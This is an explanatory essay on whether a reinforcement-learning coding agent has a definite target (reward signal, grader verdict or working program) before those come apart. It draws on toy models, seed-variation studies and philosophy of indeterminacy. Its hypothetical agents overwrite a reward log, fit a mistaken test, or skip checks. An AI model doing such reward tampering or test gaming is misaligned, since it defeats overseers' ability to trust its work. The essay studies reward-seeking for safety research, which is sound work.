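# Whether a Trained Agent Has a Definite Reward Target Before Its Candidate Targets Come Apart

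## The question and a running example

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system attempts a task, some process gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models use it widely, especially for programming, where a computer can check the work.

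The reward stands in for something the developers care about, such as a program that works. For long stretches of training, a high reward number, approval from the checking process and the result the developers wanted may all occur together. The question is whether, at the end of such training, the system already pursues one of these rather than the others, or whether there is no fact about which one it pursues until it meets a situation where it can get one without the others.

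The question bears on a current worry in AI safety about reward-seekers, which are models that represent the process rewarding them and let their beliefs about that process guide their behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, explains why such models are hard to spot. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended result. Much of the discussion assumes that a given model is already one or the other.

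### How scores become weight changes

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called its weights. In the standard vocabulary, which Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, an agent interacts with an environment, and its policy selects an action given the agent's current state. An episode is one complete run of this interaction. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the model outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The model is therefore the policy, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats the two terms as interchangeable. "Policy" here always means this function from inputs to action probabilities.

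The simplest rule for changing the weights, known as REINFORCE, fits on one line. In the notation of Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is

Δθ = α (r − b) e

where θ stands for the weights and Δθ for the change to them. The term e is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The reward is r, and b is a baseline, often simply the average reward over recent attempts. The step size α is a small positive number. An attempt that beats the baseline becomes more likely next time, and an attempt that falls short of it becomes less likely.

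*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a concrete version. The model writes sixteen programs for each problem, and under the conventional scheme a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. If four of the sixteen pass, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO, a common algorithm, subtracts that average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.43. Each passing program then scores roughly +1.73 and each failing program roughly −0.58, so training makes the four passing programs more likely and the twelve failing ones less likely. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Each training run handled 64 problems at a time for 768 updates, or nearly 790,000 programs in total.

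The reward enters this arithmetic only as a multiplier. The policy in such a set-up receives the problem as input but not the score, and the formula does not depend on where r came from. So the method does not by itself make the network pursue reward. As Højmark and colleagues note, a model can act in ways that reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all. Some trained networks may well represent reward and aim at it, but that claim needs evidence about those particular networks.

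Eventually the developers stop updating the weights, which freezes the network. Developers can also freeze one model while they train another. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the annotations needed to prove a program correct, froze it, and then used it as a helper while they trained a second model to write whole programs. A frozen network always gives the same probabilities for the same input, but the actions drawn from those probabilities can differ between runs.

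### A coding agent, a grader and a log

The running example is a coding agent asked to write a program that takes a list of numbers and a number to look for, and returns the first place in the list where that number occurs. Ma and colleagues use this task to illustrate their own method. A grader runs tests on the agent's program and issues a verdict of pass or fail. A script records the verdict in a log as 1 or 0, and the learning algorithm reads the log entry and uses it as r.

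This chain contains three things the agent might be pursuing. The signal is the number that the update uses, here the log entry. The grader's verdict is the pass or fail from the tests. The intended outcome is a program that works. By stipulation, every working program in training passes its tests and is logged as 1, and every broken program fails its tests and is logged as 0.

Suppose a second team repeats the training with the same starting weights and the same random draws, but takes r from an infallible programmer's inspection of each program rather than from the log. Every r has the same value as before, so the update rule produces the same weight changes and the two teams end up with identical networks. The finished weights therefore don't depend on which of the three quantities the developers "really" rewarded.

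Actual training rarely satisfies this stipulation. A test suite covers only some of the possible inputs, so a program can pass and still be wrong on the rest, a problem Ma and colleagues set out to solve. Li and colleagues found that rewarding programs for the share of tests they pass can reinforce programs that merely fit the tests provided. The published example closest to the running example, in Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), allows for mistaken test cases, so an agent that cares only about passing the correct ones gets less reward than it could. Wherever such episodes occur, training pushes towards one candidate and away from another. The stipulation removes that push, which sharpens the question. It is an idealisation, and how far any conclusion carries over to a real system depends partly on how often the candidates diverged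 during that system's training.

The candidate targets can diverge in two ways. The first occurs when the grader is flawed. Suppose one test supplies the list 4, 7, 7 and asks for the position of the number 7. The correct answer is the second position, but the test's writer entered the third by mistake. No other test contains a repeated number, so a program that returns the last occurrence passes every test and earns a 1 in the log, while a correct program fails. The broken program does better on the signal and the verdict, even though it doesn't produce the intended outcome.

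It matters that the test is wrong and not just missing. If the suite had contained no list with repeats, both programs would have passed. They would have received the same signal and the same verdict, so an agent pursuing either the signal or the verdict could have written the working program by luck or habit. Missing tests are probably more common than wrong ones in practice, but they give weaker evidence of what an agent is pursuing.

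In the second case, the tests are sound and the agent can write to the log. Its program is still broken, and it has one action left. It can attempt a repair, which would succeed half the time, or overwrite the log entry with a 1. The repair has an expected signal of 0.5 and overwriting guarantees a signal of 1, so overwriting is better if the target is the signal. But overwriting leaves the program broken and the grader's verdict a fail, so the repair is better if the target is the verdict or the intended outcome.

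| Candidate target | Training episodes | Flawed grader | Altered log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | working program | program that returns the last occurrence | overwrite the log |
| Grader's verdict | working program | program that returns the last occurrence | attempt the repair |
| Intended outcome | working program | program that returns the first occurrence | attempt the repair |

Neither case alone distinguishes all three candidates, but together they do, because each row of the table has a different pair of choices. The one pair missing from the table is that of an agent that writes the correct program against the flawed grader and also overwrites the log. Nothing guarantees that a trained network will match any of the rows. Mallen and Shlegeris seriously consider the possibility that training produces a patchwork of narrower motivations, each active only in certain contexts.

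The candidates can be divided further. Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish the number stored in the log files from the reward that the update uses. In their version, an agent that tampers with the log gains nothing in training, because the update gets its number from elsewhere. In the running example, the update reads the log, so the two are the same. They differ again once the network is frozen, because the log entry may still be there but no update will ever read it. For most purposes, "signal" can mean the number an update would read if somebody ran one.

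### Three questions that are easy to run together

Suppose someone gives you the complete record of training, including every program, verdict and log entry, and asks what the agent is pursuing. They might mean at least three things.

They might be asking what an observer can tell from the record. An observer can tell very little, because the example is set up so that all three hypotheses predict the same record. The observer might still prefer one hypothesis because it seems simpler or more natural.

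Or they might be asking what the training data caused. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020), which is not about reward, calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models from the same data that score equally well on fresh examples of the same kind. Arbitrary choices in the procedure don't affect those scores but can have large effects on how the model handles new kinds of input. For the coding agent, two runs on coinciding episodes that differ only in their random starting weights might produce one network that would overwrite the log and another that would attempt the repair. The data would then explain why both write good programs, but not why they differ. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, makes a similar point about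 motives, that very similar behaviour in training can go with radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

The remaining question, and the one at issue here, is whether there is a fact about which candidate a particular trained network pursues when its weights are frozen and it has not yet encountered a flawed grader or an open log. Answers to the other two questions do not settle this one. Even if the training data did not determine the target, the random starting weights may have done so. The network may also have a definite target even if an observer cannot tell which one it is.

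Philosophers distinguish two possibilities here, underdetermination and indeterminacy. Underdetermination means that the available evidence does not show which hypothesis is true, though one may be. Indeterminacy means that there is no fact about which is true, so no further evidence could reveal one. Consider a commuter who always takes the 8:05, which has always been both the fastest train and the emptiest. Her travel history does not show whether she cares about speed or about avoiding crowds. She may know that she cares about speed, in which case the history underdetermines the answer and asking her would supply it. Or she may never have had to choose between the two and may never have formed a preference, in which case there is arguably nothing yet to find out.

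The best-known claim of indeterminacy is W. V. Quine's, about language. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, states it as the view that the question of how to understand another person's sentences has no unique correct answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the idea to later accounts of belief as well as meaning. Daniel Dennett extends it to the functions of evolved and manufactured things, and holds that where more than one interpretation is well supported, "there is no fact of the matter." Inferring an absence of fact from a tie in the evidence is justified only to the extent that we have reason to think nothing outside that evidence could break the tie. For the coding agent, the weights are an obvious place to look beyond the training record, since anyone with access to them can run the network on new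 inputs or examine its internal workings.

### Four possible answers

One answer, the dispositional account, is that behaviour determines the target. On this view, there is already a fact about what the network would do with a flawed grader or an open log, even if neither situation ever arises, and the network's target is whichever candidate best fits everything it does and would do.

On a representational account, the target depends on what the network's internal states stand for and how they drive its actions. Two networks with the same outputs could therefore, in principle, have different targets.

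The target may also not be fixed yet. In that case, there is no fact about which candidate is the target until the network encounters an episode that separates them, and the first such episodes would help create that fact. Similarly, Dennett imagines a tribe that has only ever applied the word "glug" to methane and would have to decide what the word covers after learning some chemistry.

The most sceptical answer is that nothing ever settles what the network's target is, because rival descriptions of it will still fit however much anyone learns about the network's behaviour and mechanism. Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about whether a person who says "plus" has meant addition all along or "quus", a rule that agrees with addition on every sum the person has worked out so far.

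## What frozen weights already settle about untested situations

The dispositional account relies on facts about what a network would do in situations it has never met. A frozen network's weights determine these facts, because the network turns any input into action probabilities through the same arithmetical steps, whether or not the input resembles anything in training. The formula 3x + 2 equals 3,000,011 at x = 1,000,003, even if nobody has ever calculated it. Likewise, the coding agent's weights determine the probability of each possible action after a message showing that the log can be edited, even if nobody ever sends that message.

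A language model can read only so much text at once, so the number of possible inputs is finite. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that this limit confines training to a finite set of types of context. Still, a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10^5000 different texts a thousand items long. The model gives each of them a definite set of output probabilities.

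A claim such as "given exactly this input, the agent would overwrite the log with probability 0.17" is true or false as soon as training ends. Anyone who has the weights can check it by running the network. Running a frozen network doesn't change its weights, so the check doesn't create the fact, though further training could change the answer.

### A model with three weights

A toy model shows where the answers come from. Suppose the agent always chooses between two actions, A and B, and predicts three things about each: whether it will yield the signal, whether the grader will approve and whether the intended outcome will follow. Write the predictions as a list f of three numbers in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In training, a working program has f = (1, 1, 1) and a broken one has f = (0, 0, 0). Three weights, w, set how much each prediction counts:

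log-odds of choosing B over A = w · (f(B) − f(A))

The dot means "multiply the matching entries and add the results". Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−x), so log-odds of 0 are an even chance. The three separate predictions are an assumption of the model. A real network might make none of them, or might combine two of them.

A random initialisation might set the weights to (0.2, −0.1, 0.4). In training, B is the working program and A is the broken one. The difference f(B) − f(A) is (1, 1, 1), so the log-odds are the sum of the weights, 0.5, and the agent writes the working program 62% of the time.

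The REINFORCE update to the three weights includes a direction term e, which depends on P, the current probability of the working program. If the agent writes the working program, e is (1 − P) times (1, 1, 1). If it writes the broken one, e is −P times (1, 1, 1). The three entries of e are equal in both cases, so every update adds the same number to all three weights, whatever the reward, baseline and step size.

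Suppose these additions come to 1.5 over training. The weights end at (1.7, 1.4, 1.9), which sum to 5, and the agent now writes the working program 99.3% of the time. But the outcome's weight still exceeds the signal's by 0.2 and the verdict's by 0.5, as it did at the start, because no training episode affected those gaps.

When the frozen agent is given the flawed grader, the correct program, which returns the first occurrence, has f = (0, 0, 1), and the incorrect program has f = (1, 1, 0). The log-odds of the incorrect program are 1.7 + 1.4 − 1.9 = 1.2, so the agent chooses that program, which the signal and the grader both favor, about 77% of the time.

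In one version of the altered-log case, the repair is certain to work but the script that records verdicts has crashed. A repair would bring approval and a working program but no log entry, so f = (0, 1, 1), while overwriting the log has f = (1, 0, 0). The log-odds of overwriting are 1.7 − 1.4 − 1.9 = −1.6, so the agent overwrites the log about 17% of the time.

A second agent might start at (−0.5, −0.4, 1.4). These weights also sum to 0.5, so at every point in training this agent is as likely as the first to write a working program. With the same random draws, it writes the same programs, earns the same rewards and receives the same updates, so the two training records are identical. But its weights end at (1.0, 1.1, 2.9), and it sides with the flawed grader only 31% of the time and overwrites the log 5% of the time.

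Many training set-ups add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction λ at each update. The reward changes all three weights equally, so only the decay changes the gaps between them. After n updates, each gap is (1 − λ)^n times its original size. With λ at 0.001, about 2,300 updates reduce the gaps to a tenth. If the reward keeps the sum of the weights at 5, the first agent ends at (1.67, 1.64, 1.69).

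An agent whose starting gaps have decayed away still has a preference in the new cases. Its equal weights make it favour whichever action satisfies two of the three predictions, so it sides with the flawed grader 84% of the time. If the network instead had a single prediction covering both signal and verdict, two equal weights of 2.5 would balance, and the agent would side with the flawed grader only 50% of the time. Weight decay removes the influence of the random start, but the agent's choice still depends on how the network divides the situation into predictions.

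The result also depends on how strongly the network represents each prediction. If the prediction about the signal takes the value 2 where the others take the value 1, each update moves the signal's weight twice as far, and that weight is then multiplied by 2 when the agent chooses, so the signal gains four times as much influence as either of the others. Starting from the first agent's influences of (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), training to the same 99.3% gives (3.2, 0.65, 1.15), and this agent overwrites the log 80% of the time.

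| Agent | Influence of signal, verdict and outcome after training | Working program in training | Sides with flawed grader | Overwrites log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First start | 1.7, 1.4, 1.9 | 99.3% | 77% | 17% |
| Second start | 1.0, 1.1, 2.9 | 99.3% | 31% | 5% |
| First start with weight decay | 1.67, 1.64, 1.69 | 99.3% | 83% | 16% |
| First start with a stronger signal prediction | 3.2, 0.65, 1.15 | 99.3% | 94% | 80% |

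Real agents can follow similar arithmetic. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Training did not require the agents to distinguish "go to red things" from "go to crosses". The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour did. Agents trained to reach one object and then another kept some attraction to features of the first, even those the second lacked.

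To predict these choices, Brown and Young replaced the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulated how training would change them. In their equations, training on a single goal moves the numbers in only one direction, until the goal's value reaches a ceiling. If all features are equally strong, each feature of the goal gains an equal share of the difference between the ceiling and the goal's starting value. With a ceiling of 5, a starting value of 0.5 and three features, each gains 4.5/3, which is the 1.5 used above. They fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. But they trained each agent from only one random seed, so their results cover the effects of features and training history but not of the seed.

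For a language model, earlier training probably matters more than the toy example suggests. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a network already trained on a vast amount of text, some of it about programs, tests and people who tamper with records. Where episodes with coinciding targets leave the network's behavior in untested situations unchanged, that behavior would still reflect the earlier training.

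### What happens when researchers repeat the training

The toy model implies that training runs can agree on everything training covered and differ elsewhere. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) documented this in BERT, an early language model, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They further trained 100 copies of the same BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier added on top and in the order of the training examples. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of networks gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

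The researchers also tested sentence pairs designed to defeat the shortcut of answering "it follows" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, the hundred networks scored from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%. Guessing would score 50%, so most of these networks relied on the shortcut to some degree, and the runs differed mainly in how much. No one had arranged for the shortcut and the correct rule to agree on every training sentence, so this case only approximates the stipulation that the candidate targets coincide in every training episode.

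*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a later finding that connects the difference to the weights. Sorting the hundred networks by their scores on such sentences gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by which basin of the loss landscape they occupy. A basin is a region of low-error weights separated from other such regions by weights with higher error. The networks that would fail on the swapped sentences therefore already had something in common before anyone showed them one.

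*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) came much closer to the stipulation. It trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using only examples on which two rules agree. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main one. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Across 50 random seeds, every model scored 100% on new examples of the kind used in training. On sentences that separate the rules, the models that had stabilized scored either 0% or 100%, and with some mixtures of training data the seed determined which.

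The mixture included statements that the model only had to copy, and these influenced which rule it used for questions. Training data for one task can therefore affect which rule a model learns for another, even if the data doesn't show which rule is correct. In some runs, accuracy on the separating sentences also rose and fell during training, while accuracy on ordinary examples stayed steady. In those runs, how the frozen network would handle the separating sentences depends on when the developers stopped training.

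A trained network may follow a rule that nobody had listed as a candidate. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted every training string equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires the brackets to nest properly. A string such as "())(" satisfies the first rule but not the second. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy in training. On strings that separate the rules, most followed one of the two to some degree, but one cluster only checked whether the string began with an opening bracket. That test gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so these networks could not have reached their training accuracy by using it. The researchers suspect that it is left over from an early stage of learning and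 that the networks suppress it only on familiar strings.

The toy model cannot contain such a remnant, since its weights act in the same way on every input. Its lesson about weight decay holds up better. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that decay made the networks' behaviour on separating strings more consistent, but it favoured proper nesting in networks with two layers and matching numbers in networks with one or three, so it did not inherently favour either rule.

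These experiments used supervised learning, in which the network trains on correct answers. Results also vary between seeds in reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes language models that learned through reward to give risky advice, and several methods meant to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other questions and prompts. Only one method prevented this spread for every seed.

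Larger models may vary less between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models grew more alike, then diverged. Later in training the larger ones converged again, but the smaller ones did not. This is some reason to expect the seed to matter less in frontier systems. But average agreement on text is weak evidence about a rare choice such as whether to overwrite a log, and McCoy's hundred networks also agreed closely on ordinary sentences. Whether or not two runs agree on the untested cases, each has an answer there.

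### One description, many inputs

People usually ask what the agent would do in a situation described in general terms, such as "if it could alter the log", rather than on an exact input. That description covers a huge number of inputs. The agent might learn of its access from an error message, a comment in the code or an instruction not to touch the file, and the repair might be easy or nearly impossible.

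In the three-weight model, the answer to "what would it do if it could alter the log?" already varies within this class. In the original version of the case, the script works and a successful repair earns a log entry. If the repair succeeds with probability p, the predictions for repairing are (p, p, p), and the first agent's log-odds of overwriting are 1.7 − 5p. The agent overwrites 77% of the time when the chance of repair is 10%, 31% when it is 50%, and 6% when it is 90%.

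Philosophers call such if-sentences counterfactuals. On the standard approach, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, challenges both "most" and "similar", and both cause trouble for the coding agent. It is unclear whether the most similar situation is the one that changes the fewest words of the agent's input or the one that leaves the difficulty of the repair unchanged. Several situations may also tie. If the agent would overwrite the log in some of the tied situations and leave it alone in others, then on Lewis's account "it would overwrite the log" and "it would leave the log alone" are both false. On Stalnaker's account, both are neither true nor false.

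Conditionals as ordinarily used are even harder to establish, because they seem to cover the different specific ways their antecedents could be true. *Unspecific antecedents*, a paper on such conditionals, uses the example "If Bob had wine, his medication would cause a severe reaction", which seems to imply that red wine would cause one. Similarly, "if it could alter the log, it would leave it alone" seems to imply that the agent would leave the log alone however it got access and however hopeless the repair. A developer who has tried twenty versions of the situation has not established that general claim.

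The network's behaviour is still definite even though the question is vague. One can make the question precise by giving the exact input, or by specifying a collection of inputs and asking how often the agent overwrites the log across them. That frequency is as definite as the agent's behaviour on each input. But someone has to choose the collection, and two reasonable choices could give quite different frequencies for the same frozen network.

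### Sampling and rounding

Even an exact input usually fixes only the probabilities of actions. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek argues that chance undermines most of what we say about what would happen. According to a 2007 blog post on the paper, the main argument is that if there is any chance of a different result, however small, the expected result might not happen, so it is false that it would. On this view, it is false that the first agent would write a working program in an ordinary training episode, since it fails 0.7% of the time.

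Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, replies that there may be basic, unobservable facts about how chancy events would have turned out. If so, there is a fact about which action the agent would have drawn, in addition to the probability of each action. We don't need to settle this dispute to answer the question about targets. Both sides can accept that the agent would have a 17% chance of overwriting the log, and it is hard to see how the result of a draw that never happened could be relevant to what the agent pursues.

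One can also treat the random draw as part of the input. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) does this in its mathematical model of intention by giving the agent a private random seed. Fixing the policy, the seed and every other chance factor then fixes everything that follows, including the action.

Rounding is a more practical complication, because computers store numbers to limited precision and the order of additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20, which yields 0, while doing the subtraction first yields 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of its additions.

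The company asked one large model about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times, always taking the most probable next token, and received 80 different replies. All thousand replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that the number of requests no longer affected the order of operations, all thousand replies were the same.

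Rounding matters most when two options are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by running the same models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In one example, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% on one set-up, and the order was reversed on another. With 16-bit arithmetic, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on that test disappeared. An agent that reasons at length before it touches the log could pass through many such near-ties, so "exactly this input" has to include the number format and batch size as well as the text. Where those details are unknown, the fact about the agent is a probability averaged over them.

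With these qualifications, the weights determine the agent's behaviour in both separating cases before either occurs, but this doesn't establish what the agent is pursuing. The first agent usually writes the program that satisfies the flawed grader and usually prefers repairing its program to overwriting the log, which is the pattern expected of an agent that pursues the grader's verdict. Yet its weight on the verdict is the smallest of the three, and its weight on the intended outcome is the largest.

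## From behaviour in every case to a single target

On the dispositional account, a network pursues a target T if, across a specified class of inputs where the candidate targets favour different actions, it reliably chooses the action that T favours.

The definition needs a class of inputs and a threshold for "reliably", and both affect the answer. In a class with equal shares of flawed-grader cases and cases where the log script has crashed, the first agent in the three-weight model chooses in line with the verdict 80% of the time on average, with the outcome 53% of the time, and with the signal 47% of the time. It therefore pursues the verdict at a threshold of 75%, both the verdict and the outcome at 50%, and nothing at 90%. The second agent has the same training record but chooses in line with the outcome 82% of the time and with the verdict only 63% of the time, so it pursues the outcome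 at 75%. On this account, two networks with identical histories can already have different targets.

The class also has to include both kinds of case, because flawed-grader cases alone can't separate the signal from the verdict.

Finally, the account has to specify which failures count as mistakes. An agent that aims to write working programs will sometimes write a broken one because it misread the task or trusted a bad test. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) applies Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire to language models. On this definition, an agent that desires something tends to choose actions that would help to achieve it if the agent's beliefs were true. So an agent that believes a mistaken test is correct can write a broken program to pass it and still want a working one. But Stalnaker also defines belief by how an agent would act given its desires, so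 an observer can't establish the agent's beliefs first and then use them to work out its desires.

### An agent that sides with both

Suppose we give a frozen agent inputs that each include a mistaken test. Some inputs describe the task as a practice exercise, and others describe it as writing a program that a hospital will use. The agent writes a program that passes the test in 96% of the exercises and the correct program in 94% of the hospital tasks. The table leaves out the signal because it agrees with the verdict in all these cases.

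| Class of inputs | Chooses what the verdict favours | Chooses what the outcome favours |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises only | 96% | 4% |
| Hospital programs only | 6% | 94% |
| Equal shares | 51% | 49% |
| Nineteen exercises to each hospital program | 91.5% | 8.5% |

With a threshold of 90%, the agent pursues the verdict in the first and last rows, the outcome in the second and neither in the third. Its behaviour on each input is the same in every row.

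Taken at face value, the third row suggests that the agent has no single target. The agent could also have a conditional target, which is the verdict in exercises and the outcome when somebody will use the program. This describes the agent well, matching 95% of its choices in the equal-shares class. But a long enough list of conditions will match any behaviour, including behaviour with no goal behind it.

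A single target could also explain the agent's behaviour if the agent has certain beliefs. Perhaps it always pursues the outcome, but takes the test in an exercise as the best guide to what the designers wanted. Or perhaps it always pursues the verdict, but expects someone to check a hospital's program by hand. An input stating that the test is wrong and that nobody will check the program could count against both explanations, but someone could still defend either one by suggesting that the agent didn't believe the statement.

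### One policy, many goals

Without some limit on the errors that an observer may attribute to an agent, any behaviour fits any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this. They were concerned with machines that infer what people want by watching them, but the proof covers any policy. Their formula is

p(R) = π

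where π is the policy and R is a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. Here R stands for the goal that an observer attributes to the agent, which may differ from the reward used in training. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and has nothing left to learn by watching. Someone who knew everything a frozen network would do would be in the same position.

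For any R and any π, there is a planner that satisfies the formula. The proof is to let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Other pairs are less obviously empty, such as this one:

R(situation, action) = 1 if the agent would take that action in that situation, and 0 otherwise

p(R) = in every situation, take the action with the highest R

This pair reproduces the policy exactly. If the coding agent would submit the incorrect program that passes a mistaken test, then R is 1 for submitting that program and 0 for submitting the correct one. On this interpretation, the agent wants only to do whatever it does, and it always succeeds. The policy stays the same if we reverse the sign of R and have the planner take the lowest-scoring action, but the agent is then interpreted as wanting the opposite of everything it does and always failing.

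Choosing the simplest pair doesn't settle whether an agent is good at writing the working programs it wants or bad at writing the broken ones it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits the agent contains enough information to compute π, so it can't be much simpler than π. The two-line pair adds only a few instructions to π, so it is close to the minimum in any reasonable programming language. Reversing both the goal and the planner in any pair that fits also gives another that fits and is about as simple. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

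They also argue, without claiming a proof, that a sensible description of a human being is more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to include every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This argument about complexity may not carry over to a coding agent. If a small network worked out which program would pass and then wrote it, the sensible pair might be about as short as the policy. The pairs would then tie on simplicity, and the mirror image would still be among them.

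### Assuming competence

An assumption about goals or planning can single out one target, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, but observation alone does not supply that assumption. People often agree when they judge each other's aims, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

An observer might assume that the coding agent is good at getting what it pursues, and about as good in separating cases as in training. This assumption excludes the mirror images, under which the agent fails at everything, but not the two-line pair, under which it is perfectly competent. To exclude that pair, the observer also has to restrict R to the three candidates.

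Under both assumptions, behaviour can tell us a lot about an agent's target. Suppose an agent writes working programs 99% of the time in training, but when a test is mistaken, it writes the program that passes the test 98% of the time. If its target were the outcome, a working program, its success rate would fall from 99% to 2% when the test is wrong, whereas if its target were the test's verdict, the rate would barely change. The first agent in the three-weight model is a harder case because it follows the flawed grader only 77% of the time. Even if its target were the verdict, its success rate would have to fall by more than twenty points, so a strict version of the assumption that success rates stay steady excludes all three candidates.

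The agent's competence is also hardest to assume in the cases that matter, where the candidate targets differ. Training made the agent competent on episodes where the targets coincide, and an input that separates them is unlike any of those episodes. For example, the agent might fail to notice that a test is wrong because every test in its training was correct.

Ward and colleagues need a similar assumption for their definition of intention. They say an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. So if the agent would be equally happy to leave the program broken once the broken program was guaranteed to pass, it was repairing the program to get the pass. This definition uses the agent's beliefs and preferences. They also give one that uses only its behaviour, and the two agree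 if the agent responds optimally to every such change and adapts only when it gains by doing so. A real network may respond poorly to the guarantee or ignore it.

The choice between rival goals doesn't matter for some purposes. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that when two theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, and either can be used for prediction. The same is true of goals that fit the same frozen policy. The difference matters once developers plan to change the policy. Teaching an agent to spot bad tests should help if it wants working programs but trusts bad tests. If it wants to pass tests, the same lesson might help it find ones to exploit.

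Looking inside the agent may also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and judge from the cards that her hand is stronger. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The call fits either motive, but reading her decision procedure might reveal whether she estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the labels in the procedure mean what they seem to mean.

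### Reward on the episode and return on the action

Some targets favour the same action on almost every input that a developer would think of trying. Alex Mallen describes two of them in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from an AI safety research group about variants of reward-seeking. An agent might seek reward on the episode, which the post defines as the single reward that arrives at the end. Or it might seek return on the action, which is the sum of the discounted rewards from that action onwards. The return on an action at time t is

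Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each time and γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. Suppose the coding agent takes three actions and its program passes, so that the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return on every action is 1, the same as the episode's reward. Anything that raises one raises the other equally, so an agent that targets the return and an agent that targets the episode's reward act identically. If γ is 0.9, the returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Each is a fixed fraction of the final reward, so the two agents still act alike unless they can change the number of steps.

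When training treats the actions separately, each action has a return, but there is no single final reward, so the post's definition of reward on the episode doesn't apply. For example, if the rewards after the three actions are 1, 0 and 2, and γ is 0.5, the returns are 1.5, 1 and 2.

The contrast is sharper when training keeps the single final reward and adds an approval score to each action's return, as one training method in the post does. Suppose writing extra tests of its own would raise the coding agent's expected final reward from 0.6 to 0.9, but an overseer adds 0.4 to the return on skipping them. With no discounting, the return is 1.0 for skipping the tests and 0.9 for writing them. An agent that seeks return on the action therefore skips them, while an agent that seeks reward on the episode writes them.

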